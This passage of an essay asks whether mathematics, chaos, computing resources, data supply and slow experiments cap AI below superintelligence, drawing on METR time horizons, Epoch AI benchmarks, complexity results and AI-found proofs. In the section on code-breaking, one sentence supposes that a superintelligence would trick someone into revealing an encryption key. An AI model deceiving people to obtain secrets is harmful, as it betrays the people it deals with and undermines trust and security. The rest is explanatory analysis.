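People may also come to understand Claude's proof. In October an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the same conjecture, and human experts had already unpacked that proof when Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) appeared. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, wonders whether Claude's November proof is mathematics' Move 37. If the comparison holds, mathematicians should eventually find ideas in the proof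 that they can use. McGinn's view will look much more plausible if, after decades of work, they can still only confirm that each step follows.

### Exams and ordinary work

Epoch AI calculates its index from benchmarks, which are exams for AI models. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a new record.

But such exams can't show whether a machine is better than people in kind, because people wrote the problems and already knew the answers. A machine that only just matched the best mathematicians and one far beyond them could both get a perfect score. Open problems and contests against human players are more informative.

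The same difficulty affects the time horizons published by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert would take over each task, then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. In a simple version, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

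where *b* sets how steeply the chance falls, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 27 hours and *b* equal to 1, the model would succeed at 90% of three-hour tasks and 50% of 27-hour ones.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, down from about seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kelly had written that he could find no evidence of AI doubling in power at regular intervals, but METR now has a measure on which it does. The exact numbers are uncertain. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest.

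Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI found something similar when it gave models its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say they expected ordinary benchmarks to mislead because benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train their models for the test. In October the best models scored 65% on Epoch's tasks. Three weeks later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2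 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

Long jobs are also hard because small errors add up. If a job has 100 steps and a worker gets each one right 97% of the time, only about 5% of such jobs will be free of mistakes. People make mistakes too, but they often notice them and go back to fix them.

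An automatic checker can pick out the correct proofs instead. Suppose a model finds a correct proof of some step only once in 100 attempts. If the checker rejects every wrong proof, 500 attempts give a 99.3% chance of at least one success. Without the checker, the model has 500 candidates and no good way to choose among them. This helps explain how AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that it failed to satisfy Epoch AI's managers.

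### Can a system trained on human writing surpass people?

Developers first train a language model to predict human writing, which is one reason to suspect that the model can become only as good as the people who wrote it. For example, a perfect imitator of average chess players would play average chess.

But predicting a text can be harder than writing it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). A scientist can easily copy a row of measurements from an instrument into a paper. To predict those numbers, a model would have to capture how the physical process works, perhaps better than the scientist understands it. Training rewards any improvement in prediction, even after the model could have written the paper itself.

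A model can also do better than each of its teachers by combining their choices. If 101 players each find the right move 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Edwin Zhang and colleagues showed this effect in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained a model on games by chess players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at a level of about 1,500 when it always chose its most likely move. But a vote can't correct a mistake that nearly all the players make, or produce an idea that none of them had.

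Reinforcement learning removes the need to imitate anyone. The model tries something, receives a reward if it works, and becomes more likely to do it again. Suppose a model uses a clever method in one attempt out of 1,000, and each round of training doubles the odds of using it. After ten rounds it uses the method about half the time, and after twenty, 99.9% of the time. This works even if the method is rare in human writing. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned without human games. After three days of playing against itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

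A model has to try a method at least once before reinforcement learning can reward it. Go has few enough rules that a program can start with random moves, but random typing will never produce a proof in number theory, so language models still depend on human writing for their first ideas. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mostly made models quicker to find answers they could already reach. In their experiments, when each model had hundreds of tries at a problem, models without this training solved at least as many problems as models with it. If that were always true, reinforcement learning would improve speed and not quality. But a model could not reach a proof with thousands of dependent steps by luck in hundreds of tries, so for proofs that long the distinction between speed and quality means little.

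A ceiling from human data is more plausible where people have to judge the results. If a human grader rewards answers that look right, a model gains nothing by being right when the grader is wrong. The grader's judgement then sets the ceiling, which can still be well above what the grader could produce, since many people can recognise a good novel but not write one. Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is slow to confirm. The results from METR and Epoch AI fit this account fairly well, since models are furthest ahead where a computer can check the answer and weakest where a thoughtful colleague has to.

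### Has anything stalled at the human level?

Machines now play chess and Go far better than the best humans, and they have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for generations. If the best humans in these fields had reached a limit that applies to any physical system, machines should have levelled off at about the same point. So the human level is not a barrier in these fields, whether the machines' lead comes from speed, breadth or something else.

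This also changes the estimate for a general limit near the human level. A limit on design could have stayed hidden until people built general systems close to that level. Now that they have, *d*, the chance that people would have detected a real limit by now, must be higher than it was in 2019. In the earlier calculation, *d* was 20%, and someone who began with a 10% belief in such a limit ended at 8%. If *d* is 60%, which is only a guess for 2026, they end at about 4%.

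*d* is not close to 100%, because machines do not yet match good human work in every area, let alone reach superintelligence. Claude Fable 5.2 could not meet one employer's ordinary standard on a single task. Models are improving at choosing research questions and judging arguments but are still below human level, so a limit at that level would not have shown up yet.

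## Do mathematics and an unpredictable world set limits of their own?

Russell's formula includes physics and ingenuity but leaves out logic. Mathematicians have proved that no method solves certain problems in every case, and they suspect that every method for certain others takes too long. Some tasks also depend on events that nobody can foresee, and a few, such as noughts and crosses, are so easy that greater intelligence doesn't help. These limits apply to any machine, however well designed. They undermine Russell's conclusion only if they stop machines near the human level.

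### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias published an inequality about the divisors of whole numbers that fails for some number if, and only if, the Riemann hypothesis is false. A short program can test the inequality for 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at the first failure. Nobody knew whether it would ever stop until November 2026, when Claude's proof of the hypothesis showed that it will run forever.

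Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. Suppose such a program existed, called HALTS. Someone could then write a second program, CONTRARY, that runs HALTS on CONTRARY's own code and does the opposite of what HALTS predicts. If HALTS predicts that CONTRARY will finish, CONTRARY loops forever, and if HALTS predicts that it will loop forever, it finishes. HALTS is wrong either way, so it can't exist, no matter how much speed or memory a computer has.

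People can still analyse many individual programs. In 2024 an online group that included many amateurs finished working out which of Turing's imaginary machines with five internal states ever halt on a blank tape. The slowest one that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. But mathematicians have also designed a machine with fewer than 750 states that halts only if the standard axioms of mathematics contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second theorem the axioms can't prove that it does. So somewhere between five and 750 states, there are machines whose behaviour can't be settled by anyone who relies on those axioms. This limit applies to people too, unless Penrose was right that human mathematicians do something no computer can.

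### AIXI, the ideal learner

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an ideal agent called AIXI, which shows what perfect intelligence would require. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* explains the measure of intelligence that Hutter later developed with Shane Legg. It rates an agent by the rewards it earns across all the environments a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. This measure is close to Russell's definition, and AIXI would score highest on it.

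AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes, and weights each one by 2^(−*L*), where *L* is the program's length in bits. Suppose it has seen the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8. One program doubles the last number and gives 16 next. Another calculates the most pieces a cake can be divided into with zero, one, two and three straight cuts, and gives 15 next, for four cuts. If the first program is 20 bits long and the second is 30, the first gets 2¹⁰ (1,024) times as much weight as the second. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the programs by weight.

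Nobody can carry out this calculation, because it requires knowing which programs would produce the observed numbers. A program that has printed 1, 2, 4 might print 8 after another trillion steps, or might never print again. Settling every such case would require solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

Hutter also defined a version that ignores programs longer than *L* bits and stops each one after *t* steps. A computer could run it, but each decision takes about *t* × 2^*L* steps. If *L* is 400 bits, the length of 50 characters of text, 2^*L* is more than 10¹²⁰, Lloyd's limit on the number of operations for the whole universe.

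No physical system can therefore be perfectly intelligent in this sense. That includes the brain, and we can't infer from AIXI's impossibility how far a real machine could surpass the brain.

### Problems that may take too long

A method can solve a problem and still be too slow to use. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

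This method is too slow even for a much smaller version. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 people from 100, so a computer that tested a billion groups a second would need about 17,000 years. But checking a proposed group would mean looking at only 190 pairs. If we double both numbers, to 40 people out of 200, the check grows to 780 pairs and the search to more than 10²⁵ years.

Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve this quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check this quickly. For tens of thousands of problems in NP, including the friends problem and planning the shortest tour of a list of cities, a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for all. Most experts believe that P and NP are different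 classes, in which case none of these problems has a fast method.

Faster hardware barely helps, as with the chess program that examines every possible move. If each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the work, a computer 10,000 times faster can handle only 13 more choices in the same time.

However, P ≠ NP would rule out only a method that is always exact and always fast. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a tour through 85,900 points and proved that none was shorter, although the number of possible tours has hundreds of thousands of digits. Fortnow notes that P could differ from NP while existing programs work well on the problems people care about. He writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that we are running out of real-world problems that we would need P = NP to solve.

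His main exception is breaking codes. A common kind of encryption uses a 128-bit secret key, so there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A machine that tried 10²² keys a second would take about a billion years to try them all. Unless the code has a flaw, a superintelligence would do better to trick someone into revealing the key.

### Barriers that fell in 2026, and barriers that held

Researchers often show that a problem is hard by assuming that some other problem is. One popular assumption concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver sets each variable to true or false so that every condition on a list is met. A typical condition is "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". With *n* variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations of values. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c*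 above zero. If they are right, clever methods might reduce the exponent, but the time would still grow exponentially.

The hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-found method that takes about

2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

steps, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* works for every size. Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model had discovered.

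This changes almost nothing about what a computer can do in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* how large a puzzle must be before OpenAI's method does more than try every combination. The faster of its two versions needs 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle. Fortnow adds that the result gives nothing new for the shortest-tour problem, because translating a tour into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

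Two similar assumptions were disproved in the same month. One was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of *n* numbers takes about *n*² steps. According to Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), an Anthropic model found a method that takes *n*^1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent saves about 1% of the steps, ignoring any extra overhead. The other assumption was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of *n* points takes about *n*³ steps. That exponent is now 2.9995.

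An AI proof from the same month shows that another barrier is real. Suppose a teacher wants to split a class between two rooms to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. The best split is hard to find, but a fast method from 1995 separates, on average, at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best split would. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, and other researchers later showed that if it is true, guaranteeing even slightly more than 87.8% is as hard as solving the NP problems exactly. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI's model proved the conjecture, which implies similar limits for many other problems.

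How much this matters depends on the problem. In the classroom, a perfect split would separate at most 14% more pairs than the 1995 method does, so even unlimited intelligence would gain little. The gap can be larger when a city wants to use as few guards as possible to have one at an end of every street. A simple method is to pick any unguarded street, post guards at both ends, and repeat until every street is guarded. This never uses more than twice the minimum number of guards, and the conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee a limit of, say, 1.99 times the minimum.

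A month later, AI proved a close relative of P ≠ NP. For a two-by-two table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes how, for large tables, changing the minus signs to plus signs makes the calculation much harder. There is a well-known fast method for the determinant, but Anthropic's proof shows that no method that uses only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* table in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. OpenAI released its own proof the same day.

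P versus NP was still open in early December. Fortnow expects neither people nor machines to find a proof in his lifetime, but in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) thought one might come at any time. He had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, then raised it to 96% after the result about permanents.

These results bear on Russell's question about atoms because they show that a long failed search can be weak evidence that no solution exists. One of Gasarch's listed reasons for believing the assumptions that were later disproved was that many people had looked for a faster method without finding one. He has a better reason to believe P ≠ NP, since a fast method for one of the equivalent problems would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

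### Is learning to be like a human intractable?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued that mathematics does stop machines at the human level, at least those that learn from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has better conditions than any real company. She can use any learning method and collect as many perfect examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that is slightly better than random guessing at behaving as a person might in new situations.

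Their proof starts with a different problem. Someone has a set of examples, each labelled 0 or 1, and knows that either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling these two cases apart is as hard as the hardest problems in NP.

Now suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for her own task:

1. Someone feeds her method the labelled examples as if they were records of human behaviour.
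2. The method returns a program.
3. They test the program on fresh examples. If it beats a coin, some short program predicts every label, and if it doesn't, none does.

Her method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which nearly all complexity theorists think is impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the near future can be "at best decoys" of human thought.

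Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied within months that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. To solve Hirahara's problem, a method has to work on every possible set of examples, including ones whose pattern is as well hidden as a coded message. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour. A problem that is hard in general can be easy in the cases that matter. For example, finding the largest group of mutual friends is easy if everyone lives in one row of houses and knows only their next-door neighbours.

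Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to prove that human behaviour contains the hard kind of pattern. They would also have to account for the fact that each learning system finds some patterns more easily than others, and that engineers choose systems suited to their data.

This reply seems right. The proof uses no facts about people, so the same steps would show that learning to read handwritten digits is intractable, yet banks had computers that read cheques in the 1990s. Language models also predict human writing far better than chance. Their success doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about how the time needed grows as problems get larger, but it suggests that human behaviour is not among the worst cases. The theorem does refute the claim that a single method can learn quickly from every kind of data.

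### Two weeks of weather

Even a reasoner with unlimited computing power would need accurate information about the world. In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, restarted a weather simulation from numbers rounded to three decimal places instead of six. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one. Systems in which small errors grow this way are called chaotic.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error is 100 times its original size. That takes 6.6 doublings, or about 13 days. Instruments twice as accurate add two days, and instruments 1,000 times as accurate add only 20 days.

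Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere is harder to predict than this. Errors in small features, such as a single cloud, grow faster than errors in large storms, and they spread from small features to larger ones. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from features half the size of a storm to the storm itself, and that each time the feature size is halved, this step takes 37% less time. The steps take 5 days, 3.2 days, 2 days and so on, and their sum never exceeds 13.5 days, however small the first error was. Past a certain point, better instruments extend the forecast by almost nothing. For decades meteorologists have put the limit for forecasting a particular day's weather at about two weeks.

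Machine learning has improved forecasts within that limit. In 2023, Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a model trained on about four decades of weather records. It beat the leading conventional system on 90% of measures and produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington used GraphCast in 2025 to test the two-week limit on weather forecasting. They adjusted the starting conditions of each forecast until the forecast matched the weather that followed. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. But they needed data on the later weather to find these adjustments, so nobody could have made the forecasts at the time. When they put the same starting conditions into a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, so much of the gain came from cancelling GraphCast's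 faults.

Learned models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that very small errors grow far too slowly in one such model, Pangu-Weather. The two-week limit on forecasts has become less certain, but these experiments don't show that a real forecaster could predict the weather much further ahead.

Limits on prediction don't always limit action, because an agent that can observe and correct often doesn't need to see far ahead to achieve its objectives. For example, the tilt of a metre-long stick balanced on a fingertip doubles about every fifth of a second. In five seconds, an error grows more than 30 million times, so nobody could predict which way the stick would fall. Yet many people can keep it upright by watching it and moving their hand. Correction works less well when a decision is hard to reverse, such as where to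 build a dam.

### Forecasting events

Sotala describes an argument, made by Monica Anderson in 2010 and Neil Lawrence in 2016, that unpredictability makes high intelligence much less useful. They reasoned that beyond a certain point, looking further ahead means considering exponentially more possibilities, so extra intelligence helps less and less.

Sotala answers with evidence from forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters, the volunteers who did best in contests run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Many spent only a few hours a day forecasting, so they can't have considered exponentially more possibilities. They did no better than anyone else at predicting rare shocks such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they could predict much of what would follow one.

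AI had nearly caught up with superforecasters by late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them by Brier score, the average of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the probability a forecaster gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model. It estimated that if the models kept improving at the same rate, they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

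We can't tell from these scores how much anyone could improve. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and no available information could make it more certain. A perfect forecaster would say 90% and score 0.09 on average, while someone who said 80% would score 0.10. If most questions were like this, a superintelligence would score only slightly better than a good human forecaster. But if the uncertainty comes from facts that people have missed, it could score much better.

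One large experiment suggests that some human affairs are hard for anyone to predict. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported on 160 teams that had tried to predict how children's lives would turn out, using thousands of facts about more than 4,000 families. The best entries explained only about 20% of the variation in school grades and about 5% in some other outcomes, such as whether a family would face eviction. They were barely more accurate than a simple formula that used four facts about each family. More intelligence would probably not have helped much with the same data, though better data might have.

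### Task ceilings

A task ceiling is the best result possible on a task, at any level of intelligence. In noughts and crosses, two players who make no mistakes always draw. A child can learn to play perfectly in an afternoon, and no superintelligence could then beat that child. Many practical tasks are similar. A delivery driver with ten stops has 181,440 possible round trips, and a cheap laptop can check them all in a moment to find the shortest.

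The novelist Hugh Howey suspects that intelligence in general has a ceiling. In *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, he points out that chess programs overtook people quickly, but their improvement then slowed near a rating somewhat above 3,500. Stockfish, the strongest program, was rated roughly 3,650 on one widely used list in 2025. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Programs and people play in separate pools, so the gap of nearly 800 points is only a rough guide, but on a single scale it would mean that Stockfish scored about 99% against Carlsen.

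Chess ratings have to flatten if good play leads to a draw, as most experts believe it does. Suppose a perfect player met a program that drew 90% of their games and lost the rest. The perfect player would score 55%, and the standard rating formula turns that into a lead of

400 × log₁₀(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 35 points.

The best chess programs may already be close to the game's ceiling, but the best people are well below it. Howey himself expects computers to reach a limit "at some multiple beyond us", which would leave room for superintelligence.

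### How much room is there above people?

The usual reply to all these limits is that they apply to brains too. Sotala writes that limits to prediction do not imply that people are close to them. The reply works well for the mathematical limits, because Turing's proof and the results about NP apply to any method and don't depend on how clever people are. It also works for chess and weather, since conventional computers already forecast the weather far better than an unaided person could.

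The reply is weaker for tasks that people have practised for centuries with quick feedback, because it would be no coincidence if they had come close to the ceiling. For example, we would not expect a superintelligence to tie shoelaces much better than people do.

If the best human work in most important areas of thought were already close to the limit of what is possible, no machine could exceed people by enough to count as a superintelligence.

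The AI results of October 2026 offer some evidence on whether mathematics sets limits. Multiplying two large tables of numbers is a basic step in much of computing. According to Aaronson, the best method people had found took about *n*^2.373 steps for tables with *n* rows and columns, and the new method takes *n*^2.25. Decades of expert work had left substantial room for improvement. The gain was tiny for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method from the 1960s takes about *n* log *n* steps, and the new one reduces the power of the logarithm from 1 to 0.9999999999999. That may be close to the best possible, or a better method may still be found.

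Sotala cites the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions in which experts perform well or badly. Chess masters, physicists and test pilots do well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and people who select students do badly. Poor performance could mean that the task can't be done much better, which would limit a machine too, or that people rarely find out whether they were right, which a machine might overcome. Weather forecasting was once mostly guesswork, but it improved when meteorologists developed better theories. Neither people nor machines have so far been able to predict well how a child's life will turn out.

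A small advantage can still be valuable when an agent can use it many times. A trader who wins 51% of even one-dollar bets does barely better than a coin toss on any single bet. After 10,000 independent bets, though, the trader expects to be 200 dollars ahead and has about a 98% chance of having made a profit. Extra intelligence is nearly worthless in noughts and crosses because the task has a low ceiling, but in a market a machine could make a lot of money by being right slightly more often than its rivals.

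## Are energy, money, data and law only matters of ingenuity?

Anyone building a machine that outperforms people also has to pay for it, power it and get permission. Russell's formula covers these obstacles only if they count as problems of ingenuity, which depends on how broadly he means the word.

Concorde flew passengers from London to New York in about three and a half hours until 2003. In 2026 no airline flies that fast, although physics hasn't changed and engineers still know how to build such an aircraft. Concorde used too much fuel per passenger, and many countries would not let it fly at full speed over land because of the noise. Russell's claim would be impossible to refute if we called this a lack of ingenuity just because a clever enough engineer might design a cheap, quiet supersonic airliner. Defining ingenuity as finding a design that works makes the claim testable, but leaves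 out fuel costs and noise laws.

With that narrower meaning, the formula leaves out some obstacles. How much this matters depends on whether they could prevent superintelligence, or would only delay it or limit what it could do.

### Power, chips and money

Developers have improved AI largely by using more resources. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5 times a year, and the performance that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Together, these two rates account for the fivefold growth (3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2), and most of it comes from higher spending rather than better chips. If spending levelled off and chips kept improving at the same rate, a fivefold increase in computing would take four years instead of one.

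AI companies can't keep increasing their spending this fast for long. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI tripled its spending every year until 2030, it would spend about $4 trillion that year, more than 3% of what the world now produces. At that rate, its spending would exceed the output of the entire world economy by 2034.

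Chip supply is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year and don't last longer, the largest run's share of the world's chips will double every year, which can't continue for long.

Electricity looks less likely to stop progress this decade. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute expect the largest training runs in 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts, the higher figure being about 3% of average US electricity use. But the power has to be available at the site, and a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Companies have sometimes moved faster than forecasters expected. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that Meta would complete Hyperion, a very large site, in late 2029 or 2030. By November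 2026 it expected Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice that of any site then running.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that exponential growth in computing, investment and energy will probably continue until 2030. It names nervous investors, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or power as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Growth after 2030 is much more doubtful. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–29, and that repeating the increase of the six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years.

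A slowdown like that would delay superintelligence, but would prevent it only if the first such system needed more computing than anyone would ever pay for. Carlsmith's estimates make this unlikely for *running* a system as capable as one person, since the largest data centres can already do enough arithmetic for many brains. The estimates don't cover the computing needed to *train* one.

### Dettmers on the end of scaling

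Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods that let large models run on cheaper hardware, thinks physical limits will stop progress much sooner. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published in December 2025, he complains that people who write about superintelligence treat computation as an abstract idea. He points out that smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but do less to make moving numbers around the chip efficient.

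Dettmers argues that the chips used for AI reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Since then manufacturers have relied on improvements that they can make only once, such as storing each number in 16 bits, then 8, then 4. He also argues that steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to supply much of that growth, but now developers have to pay for it themselves. He predicted that scaling would last "maybe one, maybe two more years". He thinks a superintelligence would not help, because improving itself would also take exponentially growing resources.

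Dettmers's claim about chips does not fit Epoch AI's figures, which show performance per dollar growing 49% a year, or about 3.3 times in three years. He could reply that these gains came in spurts, mainly when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and may be more one-time improvements. Dan Fu of Together AI answers Dettmers that developers waste most of the hardware they have, since training runs often use only about 20% of a chip's arithmetic capacity. But using all of it would increase usable compute only fivefold, which is about how much training compute has recently grown each year.

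Dettmers's point about exponential resources fits the evidence better. Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, while training compute has kept multiplying by five each year. But METR's time horizons have doubled every few months over the same period, so whether returns look disappointing depends partly on what we measure.

Dettmers also suggested in 2025 that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau. The results of 2026, including the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, don't look like one. His forecast of two years of scaling runs until the end of 2027, so it could still come true. Even if it does, that would not show that superintelligence is impossible. Part of his case is that true general intelligence must include physical work, such as sewing sleeves onto shirts, and that robots learn too slowly for this. But a machine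 far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking would be a superintelligence even if it couldn't do such work.

### Running out of text

Language models learn mainly from text that people have written, and the supply of it is limited. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public supply is about 300 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that models process. They expected developers to run out of it between 2026 and 2032.

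Developers can make new training data, and Dettmers himself describes a clever way to do it. In January 2026 he and his colleagues released a small programming model called SERA. To produce its training examples, they gave a larger model a correct program, pointed to one part of it, and said there was a bug somewhere beyond that point. There usually wasn't, but the larger model looked for one and made sensible improvements, such as handling a case the programmer had forgotten. With 51 kinds of imaginary bug, a program with 1,000 functions yields 51,000 examples. SERA matched the larger model on the chosen program and, with enough data, surpassed it.

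This is ingenuity in the narrow sense, and it turned a fixed supply of data into a much larger one. It works best where a computer can check the results or rough examples are good enough. Data about the physical world is harder to produce because someone has to run a robot or an experiment.

### Experiments that cannot be hurried

A drug company that wants to know whether a treatment keeps patients alive for five years has to wait five years, however intelligent its researchers are. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, discussed delays like this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he asked what "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could achieve. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Some sciences lack data, and particle physicists can't get more without a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits stop people from doing what would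 otherwise work.

Amodei guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. That is about ten times the usual pace, even with machines that think much more than ten times faster than people. He also expected intelligence to reduce some of the delays over time. For example, a trial might end sooner if a blood test at three months could predict five-year survival. The slowness of biology limits what a superintelligence could do in its first years, but it doesn't stop anyone from building one.

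Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who now runs a manufacturing company, thinks a lack of equipment also holds back AI research itself. InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026) reports an interview in which he attacked a popular argument for runaway progress. If AI does a share *s* of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes faster by a factor of

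1 / (1 − *s*).

McGrew argues that AI research is limited by a shortage of chips, not of researchers. He therefore rejects the argument that automating 50% of the work doubles the speed, automating 90% makes it ten times faster, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times faster. When he ran research at OpenAI in 2024, the company didn't have enough chips to test its ideas. He estimates that laboratories now get about 35% of the discoveries they could get from their chips, and that full automation might raise this to 90%. He compares that increase, of about 2.6 times, to the step from OpenAI's GPT-4o to its reasoning model o3. Going from 90% to 99% would change very little, and progress would again depend on how fast people could build hardware, which takes machines that must themselves be built first.

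The 35% figure is an expert's impression, and it is hard to see how anyone could know the limit of what a set of chips could discover. But even if McGrew is right, his argument implies a large jump followed by growth only as fast as construction allows. He expects machines to speed up construction too, and eventually to design and build factories without people.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains mathematically how unavoidable waiting limits the growth of AI capability. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last, the first takes a year to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times (12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on) add up to 24 months, so capability would become infinite within two years. If training and testing prevent any generation from taking less than three months, capability never becomes infinite,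 but it still grows 16-fold every year once generations take three months each.

### When ideas become harder to find

Progress may also slow because researchers make the easy discoveries first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by comparing the rate of progress in several fields with the number of people working on it. The density of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that rate took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

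In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) uses this result to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve themselves faster and faster until they are far beyond people. He also cites medicine, where a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. A machine may be better at research than people, but it would still face the harder problems that remain.

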